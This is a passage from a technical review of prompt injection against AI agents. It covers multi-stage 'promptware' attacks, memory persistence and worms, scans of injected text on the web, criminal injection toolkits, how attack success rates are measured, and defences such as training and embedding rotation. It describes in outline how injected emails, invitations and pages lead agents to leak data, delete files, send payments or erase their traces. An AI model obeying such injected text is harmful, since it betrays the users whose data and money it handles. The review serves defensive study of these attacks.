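Some reports of hijacked agents do not involve injected text. The security firm Manifold found that any other browser extension could make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, read a user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Constantin (2026) explains in *AI agent security* that Claude's extension started certain built-in tasks when the user clicked, but did not check whether the click was genuine, so another extension could forge one. That makes Claude for Chrome a confused deputy, but perfect instruction-data separation would not have prevented the attack, because the model was carrying out a task that its own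 software had given it.

### Attacks in several stages

After the model first followed the injected instructions, the Copilot memory attack stayed in memory for later conversations, and the AgentCore attack spread to more agents. Brodt and colleagues argue that the name "prompt injection" obscures this persistence and spread. They call such attacks promptware, meaning input that exploits an application's language model to do what malware does. They also think the comparison with SQL injection understates the danger, because an SQL injection mostly affects a database, while promptware can use every permission the application has.

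They divide an attack into seven stages, adapted from the "kill chain" that security teams use to describe conventional intrusions, and apply the scheme to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. The last column shows how many of the 36 include each stage.

| Stage | What happens | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Injected text enters the context window. | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something that its training or its instructions forbid. | 33 |
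| Reconnaissance | The hijacked model finds out which files, tools and agents it can reach. | 1 |
| Persistence | The injected text survives into later sessions. | 17 |
| Command and control | The attacker sends the hijacked application new instructions over time. | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users. | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the result, such as stolen data or a payment. | 36 |

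An attack can skip stages, though command and control requires persistence first. In October 2024, a researcher planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that made it keep fetching new instructions from a page the attacker controlled. Before then, an attacker had to decide everything when writing the injected text. Lateral movement can work through a worm, a program that copies itself from victim to victim. Morris II, a worm demonstrated in March 2024, got email assistants to include the injected text in the messages they sent, where other people's assistants would read it.

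Lateral movement can also have physical effects. In an August 2025 demonstration, a calendar invitation led Google Assistant to operate devices in the user's home and start covert surveillance through Zoom.

The scheme is useful because it separates questions that a single label groups together. If nobody can reliably keep injected text out of the context window, it matters a great deal whether that text can write to memory, reach another agent or run a program, and a company can guard against each of these separately. The stages also distinguish EchoLeak, which stole data that one user's assistant could read, from the AgentCore attack, which turned one compromised agent into many.

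Brodt and colleagues also claim that attacks are getting longer, but their evidence for this is weaker. None of the three attacks from 2023 had four or more stages, compared with 7 of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 since. That makes 22 in all, although the paper's abstract says "at least twenty-one". Most of the increase came between 2023 and 2024, and the 2023 figure is based on only three cases. The later rise, from 58% in 2024 to 71% since, comes from a sample of attacks that the researchers chose for their prominence.

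Brodt and colleagues' way of counting also adds stages. Their table gives EchoLeak four. They count an email as persistence if it stays in the victim's mailbox until the assistant retrieves it, so almost any attack by email would qualify. They count the retrieval system's automatic mixing of that email with internal material as privilege escalation, although they define that stage as jailbreaking. On a stricter count, EchoLeak would have two stages, entry and theft. Brodt and colleagues accept that the boundaries are not always sharp and offer the scheme as an aid to thinking.

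The number of attacks recorded in each period depends more on researchers' activity than on attackers'. Eight of the 21 recent cases date from August 2025, when Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, was publishing a report every day on a different flaw in AI tools. According to *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025), he had covered ten products by the middle of the month, including ChatGPT, Claude Code, Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot. All ten were open to well-known kinds of prompt injection. His reports are strong evidence that the weakness was widespread, but they don't show how many people were exploiting it.

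One entry in the table did involve real money. Freysa, an AI agent in control of a cryptocurrency wallet, was a public game whose organisers invited people to try to talk it into handing over the funds. In November 2024, somebody persuaded it to transfer $47,000, partly by posing as an administrator. Brodt and colleagues nevertheless call this a heist and the first real-world financial impact of promptware.

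### Injected text on the open web

Criminals do not publish their methods, but others can find what they put on public web pages. The largest search so far, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, reported more than 12,000 injections in 1.2 billion web addresses, a figure that is often repeated.

The study's four researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and found 27,860 matches. Many were harmless, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. After grouping similar matches and reviewing them by hand, the researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. These pages came from only 285 of the nearly 25 million hosts.

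Site operators wrote 81% of the confirmed injections. Another 18% were in material that platforms host for others, such as job advertisements, and under 2% were in comments and other visitor contributions. So the case that security experts usually worry about, in which a stranger plants an injection on someone else's page, was rare in this archive.

The researchers then added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. They sorted these by apparent aim. An injection can have more than one aim, so the counts for each aim add up to more than the total.

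| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is a bot | 3,096 |
| Override earlier instructions, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Obtain a system prompt or other secrets | 13 |

The most common text was a request for a string of random numbers. Much of this seems to reflect a dispute between website owners and the companies that scrape their pages, often against the owners' wishes. But some of it is meant to deceive. Among the promotional injections, 502 were meant to force a positive review and 48 recommended a job candidate to a recruiter's system. Another 157, classified as disruption, contained commands that would delete files or database records if an agent ran them.

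Only 13 injections sought data, and nine of those asked only for a system prompt. That low count is reassuring, but the search could find only text containing familiar phrases, which a carefully written attack might not use. The researchers found that 99% of the injections tried to override the model's task, partly because many of the phrases they searched for were orders to ignore earlier instructions. They also looked only at public pages and server responses, so they would have missed an attack like EchoLeak, which travelled by email.

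Google searched several editions of Common Crawl to see how prompt injections on the web were changing. It searched for typical phrases, used its model Gemini to classify each text by purpose, and then had people review the results. The number of injections it classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Google did not publish the numbers behind that percentage, which would fit a rise from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The totals seem to have been small, since the post mentions only "a small number" of injections aimed at stealing data. These were cruder than the other kinds, and Google's example was a site owner's experiment. Some other pages contained instructions for an agent to delete the files on its user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to work. The archive leaves out most social media, where Google says people have also seen injections.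 Google is studying social media separately.

The security firm Forcepoint looked at live web pages at about the same time. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint saw the same wording on several domains and took it as a sign of "organized tooling". Forcepoint may be right, but shared wording is weak evidence, because harmless injections are just as repetitive, since people copy them from one another. In the larger scan, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and one that told AI systems to repeat a fixed piece of text endlessly appeared on 1,018 hosts.

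### What criminals have tried

A few cases go beyond pranks and quarrels. The security research group Unit 42 found a scam page with injected text in its code, meant to make the AI systems that check advertisements before publication approve the scam. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* covers injections of this kind that the group observed in use, and other security firms cite the scam page as a rare concrete example. The harm would come from a mistaken approval, which people would rely on when they saw the advertisement. The attack did not need private data or a way to send it out.

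In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. Agents that can shop or pay on a user's behalf are obvious targets. The pages are evidence of attempted attacks, but confirming that an agent paid would require a victim's records.

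The newest evidence is Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, which describes a criminal market for prompt injection tools on closed forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, dates it to July 2026. The tools produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages that already contain injected text. Sellers were also planning to put such text in online advertisements, so that it would load on pages whose owners had nothing to do with the attack.

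Proofpoint sells protection against malicious email, so it has a commercial interest in the threat, and it is the only source for the price. It saw advertisements and samples, which do not show how many people have bought the tools or whether they work. It doubts that one of them works, because the tool puts its instruction to send off all the user's spreadsheets in a part of a PDF file that an agent may never read.

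Even so, the samples fit what researchers had demonstrated earlier. A calendar invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before they have accepted it, and an assistant that summarises the day's meetings will then read it. A PDF file with an injected sentence also passed a scan by many antivirus products because it contained no malicious code. The tools add convenience, since a buyer would not have to know how prompt injection works.

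Proofpoint also speculates that criminals have been slow to adopt prompt injection because deceiving people still works very well, which leaves little incentive to learn how to deceive their software. It expects more criminals to adopt the technique as companies deploy more agents that are worth attacking. Google makes a similar forecast because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can now automate much of their own work.

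The small number of recorded crimes may also reflect how hard they are to notice. When a confused deputy leaks a file, the logs show an authorised assistant opening a file and making a request, both of which it is permitted to do. After an attack like EchoLeak, no employee would remember clicking on anything. An investigator would need to find the text the assistant had read beforehand, which may be gone. One of the calendar invitations Proofpoint saw contained instructions for the agent to delete the injected text after uploading the data.

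## How often do attacks succeed?

Reports of real attacks can't provide a success rate, because nobody records the attempts that fail. Researchers and vendors therefore attack test systems and count how often they succeed. The rate for a single model can range from 0% to nearly 80%. VentureBeat reports an example from the system card (a vendor's account of how it tested a new model) that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When the model worked as a coding agent in a constrained environment, all 200 attempts failed. When it worked through a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

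An attack success rate means little unless readers also know how many attempts the attacker had, whether the attacker could learn from failures, which tools the agent used, and who or what judged the outcome.

### What a test counts

AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks, is one of the tests researchers use most. Its four parts cover office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. Each part lists ordinary user tasks and attackers' goals, and a test case combines one of each. Chang and colleagues labelled 949 such combinations, 560 of them in the office part.

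In each run, the test software plants injected text where the agent will read it, lets the agent work, and then checks two things. If the clerk's invoice were a test case, it would check whether the outside address received a copy and whether the clerk got a summary. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, define the usual measures from these checks. Let A_i be 1 if the attacker's goal was reached in run i and 0 if not, and let U_i be 1 if the agent completed the user's task. Over N attacked runs,

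attack success rate = (1/N) Σ A_i

utility under attack = (1/N) Σ U_i

A third measure, benign utility, is the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack. Without the two utility measures, an agent that refused to open any invoice would get a perfect score.

A person or a program has to decide whether A_i is 1, and the result depends on the judge. In INFUSE, their test of command-line agents, Nguyen and colleagues scored every run in two ways. A program inspected the test machine for traces of the attack, such as a changed file or a request to the attacker's server. A language model also read the record of the run and decided whether the injected text had influenced the agent's actions. Noticing or quoting the text did not count as influence.

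Averaged over 19 models, attacks succeeded 15.4% of the time according to the program and 19.6% according to the language model. The second figure is more than a quarter higher, although both are based on the same agent behaviour. A program may miss cases where an agent starts the attacker's task but doesn't finish it, and a language model may report influence where there was none. It isn't obvious which figure is right, and readers can't see the difference if a study reports only one.

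### One attempt and a hundred

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that attempts are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the next. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100).

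| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

By the same formula, if the true success rate were 1.5%, 200 independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score as a coding agent is therefore good evidence against a rate of 5%, but weak evidence against a rate of 1%.

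The same model's other results show that real attempts are not independent. At 17.8% per attempt, the formula gives the attacker an 86% chance of getting in within 10 attempts and practical certainty within 200. The actual figure after 200 was 78.6%. Working backwards from that figure would give a rate of about 0.8% per attempt, less than a twentieth of the real one.

The most likely reason is that some test cases are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time on ten of 100 cases and never works on the other ninety. The average success rate is 1% per attempt. After 100 attempts on each case, the attacker will almost certainly have broken all ten weak cases and none of the others, which is 10% of cases rather than the 63% the formula gives. For a given average, such differences always make the result lower than the formula's prediction, because the formula's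 curve flattens as p rises.

Learning has the opposite effect. An attacker who can see why one attempt failed may write a better one. The success rate then rises with each attempt, and the formula's estimate is too low because it uses the rate for the first. The 63% is a useful warning about small percentages, but the true figure could be higher or lower.

The relevant success rate depends on the attack. Someone who puts an injection on a popular web page makes one attempt on each agent that reads it. At an average success rate of 1%, 10,000 agents would yield about 100 expected victims, whether or not the attempts are independent, because expected values add. Someone who wants a particular firm's invoices needs only one success against that firm's assistant, so the rate after many attempts matters more. Unlike a tester, this attacker risks being noticed by the firm with each failed email.

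### Different agents and different tasks

In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, attacks typed directly into a chat rarely worked, while those that arrived through tools and outside content worked more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A low attack success rate for a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to how the same model will do as an email assistant. The gap between Claude Opus 4.6's two results also suggests that the interface matters, but it may not explain the whole gap, because the graphical agent also had extended thinking switched on (a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts).

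The choice of model matters at least as much. Nguyen and colleagues gave every agent the same shell and the same 40 tasks, and attacks succeeded 3.2% of the time against the most resistant model and 41.9% against the least resistant. General ability explains little of this difference. The correlation between attack success rate and score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, was −0.28. More capable models tended to be slightly more resistant, but with only 19 models, chance could easily produce a correlation of that size.

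Models that took more steps to do ordinary work also fell to more attacks, with a correlation of about 0.50. Longer runs give the agent more to read, but run length does not seem to be the cause, because the correlation was about zero when Nguyen and colleagues compared longer and shorter runs of the same model. Something else about the models that take many steps seems to make them vulnerable.

The average success rate can depend heavily on the choice of test cases. On a subset that Nguyen and colleagues chose because attacks often worked there, the success rate without defences was 58.2%, about three times the average for the full benchmark. Hard cases are useful for comparing defences, since a case where every attack fails shows no difference between them. But the 58.2% figure overstates how often attacks on these agents usually succeed.

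Agents rarely refused explicitly, even when an attack failed. No model did so in more than 1% of runs.

### Results for recent models

Vendors have mostly reported progress since June 2026. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan, though the model was roughly level with its predecessors across all of Anthropic's tests of attacks on agents. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described the model as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

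Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Claude Opus 5 on every injection test it included. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in its products, so customers may be better protected than the results suggest. The card also warned that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

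Statements like these compare a model with the same company's previous one. They show the direction of change but not how often attacks succeed, and a buyer can't use them to judge whether one company's model is safer than another's.

Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the system card, reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5. The rate for Claude Opus 4.8 on the same test was 2.09%, about five times as high. Both models faced 200 attempts per scenario, and the remaining risk depends on whether 0.41% is a share of attempts or of scenarios. If it is a share of attempts, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded, only about one scenario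 in 240 was vulnerable.

The table puts the main figures next to their conditions.

| Model | Source | Setting | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | VentureBeat | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | VentureBeat | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | VentureBeat | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | VentureBeat | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
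| Claude Opus 4.8 | Digital Applied | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Digital Applied | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| 19 models, from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5.4 | Nguyen and colleagues | Command line, no defences | One run per combination of task and attack | 3.2–41.9% |

Only rows from the same test are comparable. The older Opus 4.6 has a lower attack success rate than the newer Opus 4.8 in this table, 0% against 2.09%, but the two coding tests were different, and the later one may have been harder. The best results are also all for coding, and they don't suggest that agents that click through web pages have become equally hard to attack. Anthropic upgraded Fable and Mythos again on 9 November, so these models already have successors (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

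### Attackers who adapt

He and colleagues distinguish static attacks, in which the tester plants a prewritten text once, from attacks that the attacker keeps revising after seeing what the agent did. Machine learning papers sometimes call an attack adaptive when the attacker merely knows which defence is in use. An attacker who can also watch the agent and retry is considerably stronger, so it helps to check which kind a study tested.

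Even a well-defended agent can be much more vulnerable to adaptive attacks than to static ones. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) summarises results for two small models that He and colleagues hardened with their own method. Static injections succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average, while attackers that rewrote their text over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of tasks. Part of the difference arises because the second test used 40 tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded against an unprotected model.

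Those attackers were programs, but competitions have also tested human attackers. In LLMail-Inject, contestants sent emails to a simulated assistant protected by several kinds of defence, and they could change their approach after each failure. They submitted 208,095 distinct attacks. Damianakis and Psounis pooled these entries with those from another contest, in which people tried to get a secret out of a chatbot, and found that about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved the attacker's objective.

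The 2% is a share of submissions, and most contestants sent many, so it should not be read as a 98% success rate for the defences. A person who fails 49 times and succeeds on the 50th has a 2% success rate but has still broken the system. If LLMail-Inject's own share was close to the pooled one, about 4,000 of its attacks worked. The 2% figure does show that breaking a defended assistant took effort, which would matter to an attacker who had only one chance.

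Nguyen and colleagues cite a larger public contest in red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues (2026) reported that contestants attacked 13 models, including leading commercial systems with their defences in place, across 41 realistic scenarios. More than 8,000 attacks succeeded, including some against every model. This is a count, not a success rate, so it doesn't show how hard any model was to break.

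*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of published defences. It tested 12 defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, using adaptive attacks, in which the attacker can respond to the defence. The attacks got past all 12. Against most of them the success rate was above 90%, although most had rates near zero in their original evaluations. Those original figures may still have been accurate, because they measured success for attacks written beforehand.

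### What benchmarks leave out

People who face a live defence also write different attacks. The table compares Damianakis and Psounis's labels for the 13 benchmarks with those for their LLMail-Inject sample.

| Class | Benchmark templates | LLMail-Inject templates |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 67% |
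| Output coercion | 8% | 12% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 4% |

The contestants disguised their text about 13 times as often as the benchmarks do, and imitated trusted parts of the conversation about twice as often. The common agent benchmarks include only two to four classes of attack, which prepares a system badly for this. Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent, for example, use only instruction manipulation and structural spoofing, so a defence could score perfectly on either without being tested against a disguised instruction or an invented reason to comply.

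Most of the contest entries failed, so the percentages show what attackers tried rather than what worked. They also come from a single contest whose defences included classifiers that read the incoming text, and disguising an attack is an obvious response to such classifiers. A system that relied on limiting the agent's tools would probably have drawn a different mix of attacks. This is a reason for benchmarks to include attacks written against several kinds of live defence, as Damianakis and Psounis recommend, rather than just adding more obfuscation.

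Chang and colleagues found a different kind of gap when they applied their nine dimensions to nine benchmarks. Most of the attacks were visible to the user, in one piece, readable without decoding, unconditional, and not meant to change the agent's memory or settings. Attacks with other properties came mainly from a few specialised benchmarks, such as StepJack for attacks split into several pieces and Trojan Hippo for instructions that stay inactive in memory until the user raises a certain subject.

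Testing each property separately leaves out attacks that combine them. The nine dimensions form 36 pairs, and each dimension has two values, so each pair has four possible combinations, for a total of 144. Chang and colleagues found that 19 of these (13%) appeared in none of the nine benchmarks. Most of the gaps were among the 36 combinations that join the less common values of two dimensions, of which 15 (42%) were missing.

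This standard is lenient. A combination counts as covered if one benchmark has one attack of that kind, and the standard covers only pairs of properties, although the nine dimensions allow 512 complete descriptions. Some gaps would be easy to fill. For example, anyone can encode an existing attack so that a human reviewer can't read it. Attacks that wait for a condition, alter memory or arrive in pieces are harder to add because the test environment has to change.

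The number of attacks in a benchmark doesn't show how many situations it covers. LLMail-Inject has more than 200,000 attacks, but Chang and colleagues labelled it by its four scenarios, because those determine the attacker's goal and the intended effect. Stopping every attack would therefore show only that a defence works in those four scenarios. Gaps in coverage can affect results, as Chang and colleagues' rewritten attacks on GPT-5.6-Luna suggest.

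### When a larger collection of attacks made a weaker defence

Developers also use attacks to train their agents. They run an automated tool against an agent, keep every injection that works, and train the agent to resist them. In November 2026, He and colleagues reported a test in which tools that found more attacks mostly did not produce safer agents.

He and colleagues ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small models on 560 simulated tasks. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks, compared with 33% for RL-Hammer, and it found more working attacks on both models. They then trained each model on each tool's working attacks in two ways. In fine-tuning, the agent learns to repeat what it did without an attack when the attack is present. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts freely and earns a reward only if it finishes the user's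 task without carrying out the attacker's.

Finally, they attacked the trained agents on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three methods not used in training. One used fixed text, and the other two could revise their text about 250 times per task. The table gives the highest of the three success rates.

| Model and training | Attacks collected (RL-Hammer / PISmith) | After RL-Hammer's attacks | After PISmith's attacks |
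|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 4,282 / 7,132 | 27.5% (11 tasks) | 47.5% (19 tasks) |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 4,282 / 7,132 | 15.0% (6 tasks) | 12.5% (5 tasks) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 1,671 / 1,783 | 25.0% (10 tasks) | 27.5% (11 tasks) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 1,671 / 1,783 | 15.0% (6 tasks) | 20.0% (8 tasks) |

In three of the four comparisons, the agent trained on the larger collection of attacks was easier to hijack than the agent trained on the smaller one. This does not show that training on attacks is worse than no training. Only the first row shows a large gap. The other three differences come to one or two tasks, which chance could easily produce, and the two Llama collections were nearly the same size. The experiment supports fairly well the conclusion that a larger collection of attacks can't be relied on to give a better defence.

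He and colleagues suspect that the tools kept reusing a few tricks in new words. Both tools have a mechanism to encourage variety, but it responds to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had already found that their tool could satisfy this mechanism by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

To check, He and colleagues had a language model describe the strategy behind each successful attack. They then scored how well the strategies collected so far accounted for a set of unseen attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a tool kept finding new strategies, this score should rise as the collection grew. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on the Llama model, while PISmith's stalled or gradually fell after the early stages. He and colleagues also built a third tool, which gets extra reward for strategies it has not used before. Its score reached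 about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on the Llama model.

Attacks succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks against agents trained with the full PIPETTE system, which includes this tool. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. PIPETTE also trains the agent differently, so the experiment's main comparison can't separate the effect of more varied attacks from that of better training.

In all four comparisons between training methods, fine-tuning gave a lower attack success rate than reinforcement learning but also left the agent less able to do its job. The Llama model completed 40% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks before any training and only 15–16% after fine-tuning, so some of its apparent resistance to attacks may have come from getting less done.

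## Which causes do defences remove?

Most defences act on a particular cause of prompt injection, so their results are evidence about that cause. If attacks succeed less often once a network represents data differently from instructions, then the lack of that distinction was part of the problem. This reasoning fails if the defence mainly stops the agent from working, as several well-known defences do when the task is at all open-ended.

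*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on the same 60 tasks in online shopping, software projects and daily life. Every task requires the agent to revise its plan as it goes and to follow at least one helpful instruction it meets on the way, such as a request to log in before paying. Combining these tasks with attackers' goals produced 560 test cases. The agent ran on GPT-4o in every row below except Meta SecAlign, because Meta SecAlign is itself a model.

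| Defence | What it does | Tasks done, no attack | Tasks done under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the user's task | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
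| PromptGuard 2 | Looks for injections in tool results | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | Looks for injections in tool results | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI | Looks for injections in tool results | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Tool Filter | Chooses the permitted tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | Sets and updates rules for using each tool | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Plans first, then checks any departure from the plan | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
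| CaMeL | Fixes the whole plan in advance and tracks data | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Li and colleagues used one fixed attack wording, so a low rate in the last column does not show that a defence would work against an adaptive attack. They chose older models because newer ones have probably seen that wording in training. They also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which disadvantages any defence that relies on it.

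### Marking untrusted text

An application can usually identify which text came from a tool, and Spotlighting passes that information to the model. Before adding the invoice to the context window, the application puts special delimiters around the text or transforms all of it, so that it no longer looks like an instruction from someone with authority. A related method, Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, changes the separators and layout with each request. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) explains that this makes the boundary hard for an outsider to predict.

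Marking gives the model the missing information about where text came from, but can't make the model use it. In Li and colleagues' tests, Spotlighting cut the attack success rate on Claude Sonnet 3.5 from 11.9% to 3.8%, but on Llama 3.3 70B the rate rose from 11.9% to 14.9%. The rise may be chance, but Balp-Straffon and colleagues' work on system prompts would lead us to expect a large difference between models. Marking is only a partial measure, but it barely reduced the agents' usefulness.

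### Training models to rank sources

If models confuse roles partly because of what they learned, further training should help. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy, in which a vendor trains a model to prioritise the system prompt over the user's message and the user's message over tool results. StruQ, by Chen and colleagues, uses two levels. The application puts the user's request and the outside data into separate parts of a fixed format, and training teaches the model to respond only to the request.

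SecAlign, from an overlapping group, adds examples of what not to do. Each training example has an input x that contains an injection, a good response y⁺ that carries out the user's task, and a bad response y⁻ that obeys the injection. The standard form of this technique, direct preference optimisation, minimises

loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly each example counts. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the good response over the bad one by a wider margin than the original did.

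Meta SecAlign applies this method to Llama 3.3 70B. Attacks on the resulting model succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo and 9.0% on AgentDyn, compared with 11.9% on AgentDyn for the unmodified Llama. The method probably added more resistance than this difference of about three percentage points suggests. Meta SecAlign completed 55% of the ordinary tasks, while the unmodified model completed only 10%, so the unmodified model's failures at the attackers' tasks may also reflect a lack of ability rather than resistance.

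Meta SecAlign has the same architecture as the original model and still reads a single sequence of tokens, so its results are fairly good evidence that training is a separate cause that vendors can act on. Training does not remove the confusion altogether, and how much remains depends on the test, with 1.9% on one benchmark and 9.0% on another.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that earlier methods stop at three or four levels of authority, and combines SecAlign's paired responses with StruQ's format to train models to handle more levels. It also cites a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues in which open models scored about half as well when instructions conflicted as when they agreed.

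In *Know Thy Enemy*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2026) present InstruCoT, which trains a model to reason about each instruction instead of relying on where it appears. Before answering, the model lists every instruction in its context, decides whether each one violates the system prompt, and then chooses which to follow. The training data also include harmless inputs so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. Across four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, InstruCoT resisted 92.5% of attempts to change the model's behaviour, 98.0% of attempts to extract private information and 90.9% of attempts to make it produce harmful output, with no loss of usefulness.

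Even at 92.5%, about one attack in 13 still gets through. Checking each instruction against the system prompt also works better against some attacks than others. The developer of an office assistant probably wouldn't forbid it to email invoices, so the stranger's request in the clerk's invoice might not violate the system prompt. To catch it, the assistant would have to compare the request with what the clerk asked for.

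*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) makes completing the user's task part of the training goal. One stage searches for varied attacks that work, and a second trains the agent on complete runs that include them. The agent earns a reward for blocking an attack only if it also finishes the user's task, so it cannot learn to stay safe by abandoning the task.

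### Representing data differently inside the network

Even a well-trained model has to infer from context whether a token belongs to an instruction or to data. The software could instead label each token as instruction or data before the model's first layer. Two methods do this, and both require the application to specify which tokens are data.

Instructional Segment Embeddings (ISE), which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a learned vector to each token's starting vector, with a different addition for each role. ASIDE rotates the vector instead. It splits the numbers in a data token's vector into pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

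(a, b) → (−b, a)

Suppose the vector for "send" begins with 0.3 and 0.8. In the clerk's request it keeps those values, but in the invoice it begins with −0.8 and 0.3. The rotation preserves the vector's length and adds no parameters to train, so a developer can apply it to an existing model and then fine-tune that model.

Zverev and colleagues tested both methods on six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, training them on about 52,000 ordinary examples and no attacks. The standard models they used for comparison had some protection from special markers around the data and a prompt explaining them. On SEP, ASIDE raised the score for separating instructions from data by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, mostly without making the models less useful.

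| Indirect injection test | Standard | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, in-domain | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, out-of-domain | 45.0% | 36.0% |

These are average attack success rates over the six models. Almost all of the drop in the last row comes from Qwen3 and Mistral. The other four models averaged about 50% without ASIDE and 49% with it. ASIDE also helped less against attacks that users type themselves, lowering the rate by about nine points on two of four tests and hardly at all on the other two.

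Zverev and colleagues took a model trained with ASIDE and gave the injected words in SEP the vectors used for instructions instead of those used for data. They changed nothing else, and the model carried out the injected request almost twice as often. The way a network represents data therefore affects whether it follows instructions in that data.

Even with ASIDE, where a simple classifier could tell instructions and data apart perfectly from the start of processing, many attacks still worked. This agrees with Yu and colleagues' finding that a model can register the role of a command without acting on that role. ISE also gave perfect separation at the start, but the separation faded in later layers to about the level of a standard model, and indirect injections succeeded only slightly less often on average than they did against the standard model.

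Zverev and colleagues tested only single exchanges in which the application knows each token's role, as when an email client treats every email as data. Delegation would be harder to handle. If the clerk writes "do what the supplier asks for in this invoice", someone has to decide whether the invoice should still get the vectors used for data.

### Detecting injections

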